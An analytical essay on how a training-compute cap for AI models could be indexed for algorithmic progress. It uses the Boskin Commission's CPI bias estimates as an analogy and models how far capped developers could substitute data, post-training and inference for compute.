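# Substitution bias under a compute cap: estimating the capability that a training-compute index misses

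## Compute caps and the index used to adjust them

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation a developer may use to train a single AI model. Models that take more computation to train are usually more capable, and a regulator can count computation before a run begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. But every year developers get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap allows steadily stronger models. A regulator could adjust the cap with an index, much as governments raise pensions in line with a price index. Such an index can go wrong in the way that price indices do when shoppers change what they buy. The Boskin Commission, a panel of economists, estimated the size of that error for US consumer prices in 1996.

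Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train a model. It measures an amount of work, not the speed of a machine. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 5,300 of these chips running at full speed for a week. In practice it would need more, because chips in a training cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

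Developers use compute in three stages. In pre-training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text in a huge body of text. Post-training is further training on examples of good answers, on human judgements of the model's replies, or on problems whose answers a program can check. Inference is running the finished model, which doesn't change its parameters. The amount of compute used in inference varies a lot. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning, or makes twenty attempts and keeps the best, uses far more operations on a question than one that answers straight away.

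Capability rises fairly regularly with training compute. As pre-training compute grows, a model's errors in predicting unfamiliar text shrink along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, and smaller errors tend to go with better performance on tasks that people care about. Each equal step in capability requires another multiplication of compute, so returns diminish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share the same algorithms and data, the paper fits a straight line between capability and the logarithm of training compute. The average slope implies that ten times the compute adds about 0.39, a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

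### The cap in the 2025 draft agreement

For a concrete cap, take the treaty text that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote for a coalition under American and Chinese leadership. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. Their draft has three numbers:

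- It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval. The developer must disclose its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and must wait for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22 it may train without asking anyone.
- It prohibits post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. This limit is mainly for models that exist already. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP in training, and the weights of many are public. Nobody can recall those, but a ceiling on further training limits how much anyone can improve them.

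Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they use FLOP because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Their cap of 10^24 FLOP is a judgement based on the technology of mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field at the time, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. They set the cap a little below that, at a level where they do not expect current algorithms to be dangerous, even with some improvement.

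This cap would immediately be binding for leading developers, in the economic sense that it is below the amount of compute they would otherwise choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, and that the compute used to train the biggest models is growing about fivefold a year.

Under the draft, a technical body proposes new thresholds, and its Director-General can impose one immediately if delay would pose a security risk. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto.

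No country has adopted such a cap. The compute thresholds in force in 2026 trigger duties but do not prohibit training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure, but a provider that does this may train at any scale. A 2023 US executive order attached reporting duties to training runs above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Heim and Koessler defend using thresholds this way, as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but argue against using compute alone to decide a developer's final obligations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Because no developer has yet worked under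 a binding global cap, any claim about how developers would behave under one is a prediction.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations that developers need for a given capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2028 would produce what 2.7×10^25 FLOP produced in 2025. The agreement's other limits would have to tighten at the same pace. The draft lets people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities, and after three years of threefold gains the equivalent allowance would be less than one chip. They conclude that a regulator can't just keep lowering the thresholds, since ordinary consumer computers would eventually fall under them, and this is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Lowering the thresholds is the fallback.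 Inspectors would watch runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP partly to find out how much progress continued despite the research ban, and the technical body would adjust the thresholds accordingly.

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard collections of text, from 2012 to 2023, to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell. It halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8× reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 5.3×. This average smooths over jumps. The transformer, the architecture that nearly all current language models use, was equivalent to a 7.2× increase in compute, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

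This estimate is now old, and it covers pre-training only. Ho and colleagues made a newer one in 2025 with their capability scale. They model capability as C = k·ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the slope from the Llama families, and b is the remainder, which they read as the quality of the algorithms. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, compute would have to grow by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year to match that rise on its own. At that rate, a developer stuck at a fixed amount of compute would still gain about 0.3 points a year, and would cover the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about three and a half years.

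The 6× estimate is fragile because it depends on k, which comes from twelve models in three families. The Llama 2 family gives 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×, though Ho and colleagues distrust the 20× result and kept it because they saw no strong reason to drop it. They also ran the calculation on the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, and got 9×. This means the developers who get the most out of each operation have been improving faster than those with the best models overall. The 9× figure is probably more relevant to a cap, since capped developers would all be trying to get the most out of each operation.

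The newest synthesis, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), gives a lower figure. It pools four estimates at 0.92 log points a year, a factor of 2.5, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. But Tadepalli asks whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips, so he gives most weight to inference efficiency, measured by how fast the compute needed to run a model to a fixed score on a science benchmark has fallen. A training cap limits training compute instead, so his figure is only a loose check on the others. He also notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

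| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year (range) | What a 10^24 run is worth after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.8–5.3×) | 2.3×10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6× (1–50×) | 2.2×10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best algorithms | 9× (3–40×) | 7.3×10^26 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly inference efficiency | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | 1.6×10^25 |

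The last column cubes the central figure in each row. The disagreement looks tolerable over one year and becomes enormous over three.

Some of these rates may also be too high for a capped world. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some innovations help more at larger scale, so gains measured on very large runs can substantially overstate those available on smaller ones. If so, a regulator who takes the rate from runs of 10^26 FLOP and applies it to runs of 10^24 would tighten the cap too fast. Ho and colleagues (2025) also raise the possibility that gains depend on scale, but did not have the data to test it. The measured rate also depends heavily on which older algorithm is used for comparison.

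### Effective compute and the fixed-recipe index

Analysts put compute and efficiency together in one number, effective compute: training compute multiplied by an estimate of how much more each operation achieves than in a base year. If efficiency has tripled since the base year, a run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 3×10^24. A regulator who wants to hold effective compute at 10^24 does the sum in reverse and divides the cap by three, to 3.3×10^23 after one year and 1.1×10^23 after two. At that pace the prohibition in the Scher draft would come down to the level of its monitoring threshold in a little over four years. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw FLOP but much harder to measure, as the table above rather bears out. (The term has other uses. Tadepalli means by it the amount of research labour that a stock of chips can supply.)

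The efficiency multiplier always refers to some way of building a model. Call the whole combination of architecture, data, training schedule, post-training and inference budget the recipe. A fixed-recipe index is an effective-compute index that assumes the inputs other than training compute stay in their base-year proportions. The analyst looks up the FLOP, applies the multiplier for the year and asks nothing further. Several things that raise capability therefore never enter the calculation:

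- the quality of the training data, which a developer can improve by filtering and selection;
- synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote or rewrote;
- the balance between the size of the model and the length of its training;
- the precision of the numbers in which the chips do the arithmetic;
- post-training;
- inference compute, the operations that users of the finished model spend on each question.

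Post-training shows how large such an omission can be. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5× to 20× increase in training compute. A figure of this kind is a compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which training compute would have to rise, under the reference recipe, to match an improvement that came from somewhere else. Fine-tuning, meanwhile, usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. So the FLOP count hardly moved while capability moved a great deal. (Those compute shares date from 2024 and are probably too low for reasoning models, which go through long runs of reinforcement learning.)

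The historical multipliers contain some of this. In the 2025 estimate from Ho and colleagues, better data raises b just as a better algorithm does, although they excluded models trained on the outputs of other models because such training brings in compute from outside the final run. But a historical multiplier cannot include changes in the mix of inputs that the cap itself causes.

A binding cap would change the mix of inputs that developers use. Consider a developer that planned a run of 10^26 FLOP and may now use only a hundredth of that. It still has its researchers, its customers and most of its budget, so the obvious course is to spend the money, openly and lawfully, on things the law does not count, such as more careful data, more synthetic text, a longer and better-designed training schedule, and more inference on every question. The resulting model is stronger than 10^24 FLOP would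 have produced under the old recipe, but the index assigns it the same value. This is because the index's multiplier is estimated from years in which developers could buy more compute and had less reason to push the other inputs so far. The index is therefore too low, and a regulator who relies on it lowers the cap by too little. This error is called substitution bias, and the practical question is how many times more capable the capped models are, in units of training compute, than the index implies.

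The problem might be small if compute thresholds are hard to get around. Heim and Koessler argue that they are, because less compute means less capability for a given architecture and training algorithm. That is true while the architecture and algorithm stay fixed, but a capped developer has a strong incentive to change both.

The other reason is in the Scher draft itself. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list, and the draft's definition of training methods includes curating and generating data. This would block some substitution, perhaps a good deal of it. It would do less to stop a developer from spending ten times as much on a technique already on the list, which requires no new research. The definition also excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so the list does not restrict heavier use of inference. Scher and colleagues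 name future innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning as a major risk to the agreement, and say they might arrive with little warning.

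## How the Boskin Commission measured substitution and quality bias

Price statisticians knew about the error in fixed-recipe indexes long before anyone proposed a compute cap. The US consumer price index (CPI), compiled by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), measures the average change over time in what urban consumers pay for a basket of goods and services. Federal pensions and income tax brackets rise with the CPI. In the mid-1990s it set the yearly increase in slightly under a third of federal spending, so even a small error was expensive. In June 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, chaired by Michael Boskin, to estimate the error.

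Boskin, Dulberger and colleagues' *Final Report of the Advisory Commission to Study the Consumer Price Index* (1996) concluded that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Over a dozen years that compounds to about 14%. On projections from the Congressional Budget Office, it would have added about $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008. The total was a sum of four estimates:

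- 0.15 for people switching between categories of goods (upper-level substitution);
- 0.25 for switching between similar goods within a category (lower-level substitution);
- 0.10 for moving to cheaper shops;
- 0.60 for new products and better quality.

### The fixed basket and the cost of staying equally well off

In 1996 the BLS used a Laspeyres index, which measures what the quantities people bought in a base period would cost at current prices. Those quantities came from surveys of household spending in 1982–84, so the basket was more than ten years old.

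A cost-of-living index compares the least a household would have to spend at the old prices and at the new ones to be equally well off, allowing it to change what it buys. Because the household could always keep buying the old basket, its true cost of living can't rise by more than the Laspeyres index does, and it usually rises by less.

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on meat, half on beef and half on chicken. Both cost $1 a pound, so she buys 5 pounds of each. Then the price of beef doubles to $2 a pound. The old basket now costs $15, with $10 for the beef and $5 for the chicken, so a Laspeyres index rises by 50%.

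If she is willing to eat more chicken, she needs less than $15 to be as well off as before. Suppose she always divides her money equally between beef and chicken, as a person does if her satisfaction depends on the product of the two quantities. At the start that product was 5 × 5 = 25. With $14.14 she would buy 3.54 pounds of beef and 7.07 pounds of chicken, and the product would be 25 again. So she needs 41% more money, and the fixed basket overstates the rise in her cost of living by nearly nine points. The 50% comes from the arithmetic mean of the two price ratios, (2 + 1)/2, and the 41% from their geometric mean, √(2 × 1).

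The size of the overstatement depends on her tastes. Economists describe these with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when one good cannot replace another and rises as replacement gets easier. A shopper who keeps equal spending shares has an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0 she would need the full 50%, and with an elasticity of 3 only about 26%.

An analyst who doesn't know her tastes can still get close to the right answer by looking at what she buys after the price change. Her new basket costs $14.14 at the new prices and would have cost $10.61 at the old ones, a rise of 33%. This comparison, the Paasche index, understates the rise in her cost of living because it exaggerates how much substitution protects her. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two ratios, 1.50 and 1.33, which is 1.41, the right answer. It is one of the superlative indices, formulas that use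 spending both before and after the price change. Another is the Törnqvist index, which averages the growth rates of the prices and weights each by the mean of its old and new spending shares. Here it also gives 41%.

In the Commission's own example, the price of beef rises by 60% and the price of chicken falls by 20%. The Laspeyres index then rises by 20%, the Paasche by 3%, the Fisher by 11% and the Törnqvist by 10%. The Fisher and Törnqvist, the two superlative indexes, don't match exactly but are close, which is why the Commission accepted either as an approximation of the true cost of living.

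### How the Commission estimated substitution bias

In 1996 the BLS collected prices for about 71,000 goods and services from 22,000 outlets. It combined them into indexes for 207 item categories, such as apples, in each of 44 areas, and then combined those into a national index. It held the weights fixed at both levels, so the index did not capture shoppers switching from apples to oranges or from one kind of apple to another.

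Estimating upper-level substitution bias required no new data. BLS researchers had already recalculated the index with a superlative formula and compared the result with the original index. Most of their estimates of the bias were between 0.20 and 0.25 percentage points a year. The BLS then corrected this work and got a new average of 0.15 for 1988–1995, which was still unpublished. The commissioners had no time to examine the new result but adopted it to be conservative.

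The commissioners could not use a superlative formula at the lower level because nobody had the quantities. BLS staff recorded the price of a particular item in a particular shop, but not how much of it people bought. The commissioners used the geometric mean instead, which is correct if shoppers keep their spending shares constant, as in the beef and chicken example. Brent Moulton of the BLS and a co-author had recalculated the parts of the index outside housing this way for June 1992 to December 1994, and found that they rose 0.49 points a year more slowly. The BLS had since changed how it brought replacement items into its sample, and estimated that the changes removed 0.24 points, leaving 0.25.

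The arithmetic mean also has a defect unrelated to consumers' tastes. If a price goes from $1 to $1.60 and back to $1, the two changes are +60% and −37.5%. Their arithmetic mean is a rise of 11.25% per period, although the price is back where it started. A geometric mean gives zero.

The estimate of outlet bias rested on thinner evidence. When shoppers moved to a discount store, the BLS treated the lower price as exactly offset by worse service, so the CPI did not fall. Marshall Reinsdorf, a BLS economist, had compared food and fuel prices in shops entering the sample with prices in shops leaving it, and estimated the bias for those goods at 0.25 points a year. Other researchers judged that the problem affected about 40% of the index, which gives an overall bias of 0.10 points a year.

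### How the Commission estimated quality bias

More than half of the total, 0.60 points, was quality bias from goods that had improved or were new. The index records the price of a good but not what the buyer gets for it. When a model disappeared from the shops, BLS staff often compared its price directly with that of its replacement, so a better model at the same price counted as no change in price. Entirely new products entered the index late. Room air conditioners were widely sold in 1951 but entered the CPI in 1964. The video recorder entered in 1987, after its price had dropped from about $1,000 to $200.

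The commissioners divided the CPI into 27 categories, estimated the annual bias in each and averaged the estimates, weighted by spending. Gordon, one of the five commissioners, writes in *The Boskin Commission Report*, his retrospective ten years later, that they had no research budget. They relied on existing studies and extended the findings to related goods that nobody had studied. They assigned zero bias to eight categories. Earlier reviewers had assumed zero bias in every unstudied category, which the commissioners considered just as subjective as extrapolating.

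Moulton and Moses (1997), in *Addressing the Quality Change Issue in the Consumer Price Index*, sorted the 27 categories by the evidence behind them. Multiplying the Commission's rates by its spending weights shows how much of the 0.60 each kind of evidence supplied:

| Evidence | Categories | Contribution (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of particular items, extended to related ones | Appliances and electronics, prescription drugs, doctors, hospitals, entertainment goods, personal care | 0.34 |
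| The Commission's own research or detailed calculations | Housing, clothing, new and used cars | 0.16 |
| Judgement, without research or data | Food and drink, telephone and other utilities, furnishings, petrol, non-prescription medicines, personal and educational expenses | 0.11 |
| Bias set at zero | Eight categories | 0 |

The commissioners estimated that consumers would pay 10% more for most groceries, and 20% more for fresh fruit and vegetables, to choose from a modern supermarket instead of one from thirty years earlier. Spread over thirty years, that is 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points a year. For petrol, they allowed 0.25 percentage points a year for the convenience of pumps that take credit cards.

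Judgements like these attracted much of the criticism, but they account for only about a tenth of the 1.1 points. Much more of the estimate depends on extrapolating from a few good studies. Doctors and hospitals contribute about 0.17 points, and most of the evidence for that figure came from two treatments. For heart attacks, the CPI tracked the price of treatment inputs, which rose by 3.3% a year from 1983 to 1994. But patients were surviving longer, and once researchers allowed for this, the cost of a given result had fallen by 1.1% a year. For cataract surgery, an index built the CPI's way rose ninefold between 1969 and 1993, while the researchers' preferred index rose threefold. Both gaps are about 4.5 points a year. The commissioners applied a bias of 3.0 points a year, which they called conservative, to all doctors' and hospital services.

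### Why the remedies differ

Substitution bias comes from how the index is calculated, so a better formula removes most of it if prices and quantities were recorded before and after the change. In January 1999, the BLS moved to geometric means for categories covering about 61% of consumer spending. It expected this to lower annual CPI growth by about 0.2 percentage points, and a later BLS analysis confirmed the figure. The BLS also began to update the spending weights more often. The 1982–84 weights had been in use for eleven years, and by 2002 the typical lag was three years.

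The BLS dealt with upper-level substitution in a separate index, the chained CPI, which covers the months since January 2000 and uses spending data from both periods being compared. Those data arrive late, and the BLS can't revise the ordinary CPI after publication because contracts and laws refer to it. The chained index therefore supplements the ordinary one rather than replacing it. The Commission had similarly recommended a prompt monthly index and an annual one that statisticians could keep revising.

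No formula can detect a quality improvement that nobody recorded. If the chicken in the example got better at the same price, the price data would not change, so someone has to study the product itself. One method is hedonic regression, in which a statistician uses the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as screen size or processor speed, and then subtracts the value of the added features from a new model's price. The BLS adopted it for personal computers in 1998 and televisions in 1999. It requires a lot of data for each product, and Gordon reports that it had so far moved the overall CPI very little because these goods are a small part of spending.

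The BLS corrected hospital prices differently. In 1997 it stopped pricing a day in hospital and began pricing a course of treatment for a given disease. It had made the same change in 1992 to the producer price index, which measures the prices sellers receive. From 1992 to 1996, that index's hospital component rose 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the CPI's. This is good evidence for most of the Commission's 3.0-point estimate.

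Statisticians may be able to automate more of this work. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) combines hedonic estimates, some made with machine learning, with superlative formulas. The method still requires price and spending records for each item.

### The critics and the replies

Few economists disputed the substitution figures. A cost-of-living index already accounts for what a shopper loses when beef becomes too expensive and she buys chicken instead, which answers the everyday objection that counting the switch as a saving ignores her loss. If her budget stayed at $10, she would be down to 2.5 pounds of beef and 5 of chicken, and worse off. The extra 41% compensates her for this, while a person who can't switch at all needs the full 50%.

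The accuracy of the geometric mean depends on how easily people switch between goods, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. Katharine Abraham, who headed the BLS, pointed out in the discussion printed with Moulton and Moses's paper that a patient will not replace a heart drug with an ulcer drug just because the ulcer drug has become cheaper. Gordon replies that drugs make up only 1.2% of the index, and that in most categories shoppers probably switch more readily than the geometric mean implies.

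The quality estimates drew much more fire. Moulton and Moses, both at the BLS, praised the category-by-category method and accepted the evidence of upward bias for appliances and medical care. They objected that the commissioners kept calling their figures conservative without saying why, and checked several of them:

- On fresh produce, they treated a strawberry in November as a new good, distinct from a strawberry in June. The value of a new good, as a share of spending on the category, is roughly half its share of that spending divided by its price elasticity, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With an elasticity of 1, a 20% gain requires new varieties and seasons to make up 40% of spending. Fruit consumption per person had grown by only 14% of its 1995 level in twenty years, and the largest increase was in bananas, which were always available in winter. The figures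 for vegetables fitted the Commission's estimate better.
- On petrol, they assumed that a card reader at the pump saves two minutes, that a customer's time is worth $18 an hour, and that a quarter of sales use one. This gives a cumulative gain of 1.1%, against the Commission's 2.5%.
- On housing, the Commission had assumed that the average rented apartment grew by 20% between 1976 and 1993. Survey data suggested about 6%. With the correction, they thought a small bias in the opposite direction more plausible.

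The housing error matters most because housing made up 28% of the index. Gordon, in a comment printed with their paper, answered that produce, housing and petrol together contributed only 0.08 of the 0.61 points. He also gave new evidence that the Commission had underestimated the bias for television sets. The CPI for televisions had fallen by 3.0% a year since 1984, while his own index, which held picture size and other features constant, had fallen by 11.1% a year. The Commission had assumed a gap of 3.3 points, but he found one of about 8.

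Moulton and Moses also argued that the BLS already made large allowances for quality. By one calculation, its adjustments had lowered measured inflation by 1.76 points in 1995, so they said any remaining bias could be upward or downward. But the figure dropped to about 0.3 when they left out extreme cases and averaged in logarithms. Nearly all of the 1.76 came from procedures for replacing a missing item with another, such as a blue raincoat with a black one, without anyone judging the quality of either. In most categories, the Commission had also compared the CPI with independent price data, so it was estimating the bias that remained after the BLS's adjustments.

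Other participants in the same discussion asked what the correction was for. William Nordhaus doubted that the government should pay pensioners less because medicine had lengthened their lives, even if longer life belongs in a measure of living standards. James Duesenberry observed that better computers and televisions with 150 channels matter to people like the commissioners, while people who live on Social Security care more about rent and food, so a correct average can still be the wrong adjustment for a particular group.

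### Later estimates

Gordon's retrospective raised some of the Commission's figures and lowered others. His later research showed that the CPI had understated increases in clothing prices and rents for much of the twentieth century. He therefore cut the clothing bias from 1.0 to zero and changed the housing bias from +0.25 to −0.46. These changes lowered the combined quality figure for 1995–96 from 0.61 to 0.43, so the critics were partly right.

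But the chained CPI rose 0.38 points a year more slowly than the ordinary CPI between January 2000 and January 2006, even though the BLS was updating the weights much more often by then. Gordon concluded that upper-level substitution bias in 1995–96 had probably been 0.45 to 0.50 points, about three times the Commission's 0.15. On balance he put the total bias for those years at 1.2 or 1.3 points. The Commission's substitution estimate came from a clean formula and official data, but the data covered one period and the next was different. Hardly anyone had questioned that estimate, yet it was proportionally much further off than the disputed one.

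David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reviewed the evidence again in *Measurement Error in the Consumer Price Index* (2003). They put the remaining bias at about 0.9 points a year, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.4. They also identified a bias in the spending weights themselves, which nobody had quantified before. In 2017 Moulton, by then retired from government, arrived at 0.85. Brookings' *Measuring inflation* sets the three sets of estimates side by side:

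| Estimate (points a year) | Quality and new products | Switching between categories | Switching within a category | Cheaper shops | Spending weights | All sources (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 1996 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | not estimated | 1.10 (0.80–1.60) |
| Lebow and Rudd, 2003 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.87 (0.30–1.40) |
| Moulton, 2017 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.85 (0.30–1.40) |

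The 1999 change of formula almost eliminated lower-level bias. The estimate of quality bias fell by a little over a third but is still the largest item. Gordon's estimate for the mid-2000s was similar, at 0.8 points a year (0.4 for substitution, 0.1 for outlets, and 0.3 for quality and new products), and he thought that properly accounting for inventions and longer lives would raise it to at least 1.0. *Adverse Effects of Automatic Cost-of-Living Adjustments to Entitlement and Other Payments* (Early, 2023, Cato Institute) still gives about 1 point a year. *Introducing the More Accurate Consumer Price Index*, from the American Enterprise Institute, finds little dispute that the overall bias is upward.

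There is now some dispute. Argente, Hsieh and Lee (2026), in *Inferring Prices from Quantities*, find that inflation was on average 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points a year higher over 1959–2019 than official prices imply. They studied a close approximation to the personal consumption expenditures price index, another official US index, which uses much the same price data as the CPI but weights it differently. They infer changes in quality from market shares instead of measuring quality directly. If Greek yogurt improves at the same price, shoppers buy less ordinary yogurt, and the fall in ordinary yogurt's market share shows how much better the alternative has become. If that share halves while the price of ordinary yogurt stays constant, and the elasticity of substitution is 3, the quality-adjusted price of yogurt as a whole has fallen by 29%. They apply the same reasoning to the whole economy,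 starting from product categories in which they expect the measurement errors to cancel.

The sign reverses because Argente and colleagues count an error that pushes the other way. Statisticians have to put each new product in a category, and an iPad could be a computer, a television or a telephone. If these choices give too much weight to categories whose recorded prices are falling, the index understates inflation. Adjusting those prices for quality makes them fall faster, which increases the understatement. Argente and colleagues find that the total bias was close to zero before the BLS introduced hedonic adjustments. Their result depends on having started from the right categories, and it comes from a discussion paper on a different index, so it doesn't overturn the estimates for the CPI. But it shows that correcting only one of two opposing errors can make an index less accurate than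 correcting neither.

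## Expressing the bias as a number

Substitution bias has the same direction for compute as for prices. A fixed basket overstates the money a household needs for a given standard of living, so the government raises pensions by too much. A fixed-recipe index likewise overstates the FLOP a developer needs for a given capability, so the regulator sets the cap too high.

Suppose a regulator wants to keep models below some level of capability and sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, the compute the index gives for that level. If developers can reach the level with 2.5×10^23 FLOP by spending more on other inputs, a run at the cap uses four times the compute needed to reach it, and the model ends up well above it.

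### Definition and sign

The bias is the difference between two logarithms:

bias = log10(true effective compute) − log10(index effective compute)

Index effective compute is the run's FLOP times the index's multiplier for that year. True effective compute is the FLOP that the reference recipe would have needed to produce an equally capable model. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year when the multiplier is 3 has an index effective compute of 3×10^24 FLOP. If testers find that the model performs as well as one the reference recipe would have produced with 1.2×10^25 FLOP, true effective compute is four times index effective compute. The bias is the base-10 logarithm of 4, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM).

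A positive bias means that the index is too low and the cap too loose, while a negative bias means that the regulator has cut the cap further than necessary. Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplied gains into sums. A 2× gain from data and a 3× gain from inference make 6×, or 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 OOM, if neither gain reduces the other.

The Boskin Commission expressed its estimate as a rate per year, whereas this bias is a gap at one date. If developers made a single change to their mix of inputs just after the cap came in, the gap would stay the same size and the regulator would have to correct it only once. If the gap came from steadily improving data, it would widen every year.

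Testers can measure what a finished model can do, which is easier than the price statistician's problem of judging household satisfaction that nobody can observe. However, the regulator needs the figure before the training run starts.

### A developer with a budget of 100

A small model shows how large the bias could be. A developer has a budget of 100 and buys two things, each at a price of 1 per unit: training compute, C, and a bundle of everything else that raises capability, X. Output is the capability of the resulting model, and the two inputs have equal weight:

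output = (½·C^r + ½·X^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0 the formula reduces to the smaller of C and X, at σ = 0.5 to their harmonic mean, and at σ = 1 to √(C×X). Without a cap, the developer maximizes output by splitting its budget evenly, so C = X = 50 and output is 50. This even split is the reference recipe. It turns 20 units of compute into an output of 20, so output equals true effective compute.

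Now suppose a cap cuts C tenfold, to 5. The developer still has 95 to spend on X, but a fixed-recipe index is calculated as if X shrinks in proportion, to 5, which gives a predicted output of 5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with C = 5, X = 95 | Multiple of the index's prediction | Bias (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 21.8 | 4.4 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 7.2 | 0.86 |
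| Unlimited | 50 | 10 | 1 |

Substitution offsets part of the cap's effect but can't raise the developer above 50. Before the cap, the developer could have bought 5 units of compute and 95 of everything else, and it chose the even split because that gave at least as much capability. So on an unchanged budget, substitution can't add more than the cap took away, and the bias from a tenfold cut is at most 1 OOM. If an analyst estimates a bias of 1.5 OOM after a tenfold cut, something other than substitution must be contributing.

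The developer would get much of the gain without reallocating any money. If it kept X at 50 and left the rest of the money unspent, output would be 9.1 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 15.8 at an elasticity of 1. The index's error comes mainly from the assumption that a developer with less compute will also use less data and do less of everything else.

A mild cap reduces output even less. With C at 45 and X at 55, output is 49.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 49.7 at 1, so the developer has lost almost no output while the index drops to 45. A fall in recorded FLOP is therefore poor evidence of a fall in capability when the cap is only slightly below the compute developers wanted.

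Equal weights are convenient but probably wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that, for a firm that minimises its costs under constant returns to scale, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the firm gets 1% more of that input. The paper also cites an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. If training compute had a 10% share in the model, the developer would choose C = 10 and X = 90, and a tenfold cap would leave it with C = 1 and X = 99. Output would then be 55% of its uncapped level at an elasticity of 0.5 and 87% at 1, so the bias would be 0.74 or 0.94 OOM respectively. The index therefore misses more when training compute is a smaller share of the developer's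 spending. The right share for a single model is hard to determine, though, because experiments also serve later models.

### How easily inputs replace training compute

The bias in the table ranges from zero to a full OOM depending on the elasticity. Nobody has measured this elasticity for a whole recipe, and the published figures are for other pairs of inputs.

Economists call two inputs complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) calculate an elasticity of about 0.76 between the size of a model and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. They derive it from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which the avoidable part of a model's prediction error is a/n^α + b/d^β for a model with n parameters trained on d tokens. If the two exponents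 are equal, the elasticity is 1/(1 + α). The published exponents are 0.34 and 0.28, and their average, 0.31, gives 0.76. But training compute is roughly 6 × n × d, so model size and data are both components of compute. The elasticity therefore describes how best to divide a given amount of compute between them, and does not measure how far anything else can replace compute.

The evidence for data is only qualitative. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), the best models need both huge amounts of data and huge amounts of compute, which points to a low elasticity of substitution, but firms can to some extent trade compute for data by generating synthetic text. Generating that text is inference, so a count of training operations alone leaves it out, and a developer could use uncounted compute to improve the training data for a counted run.

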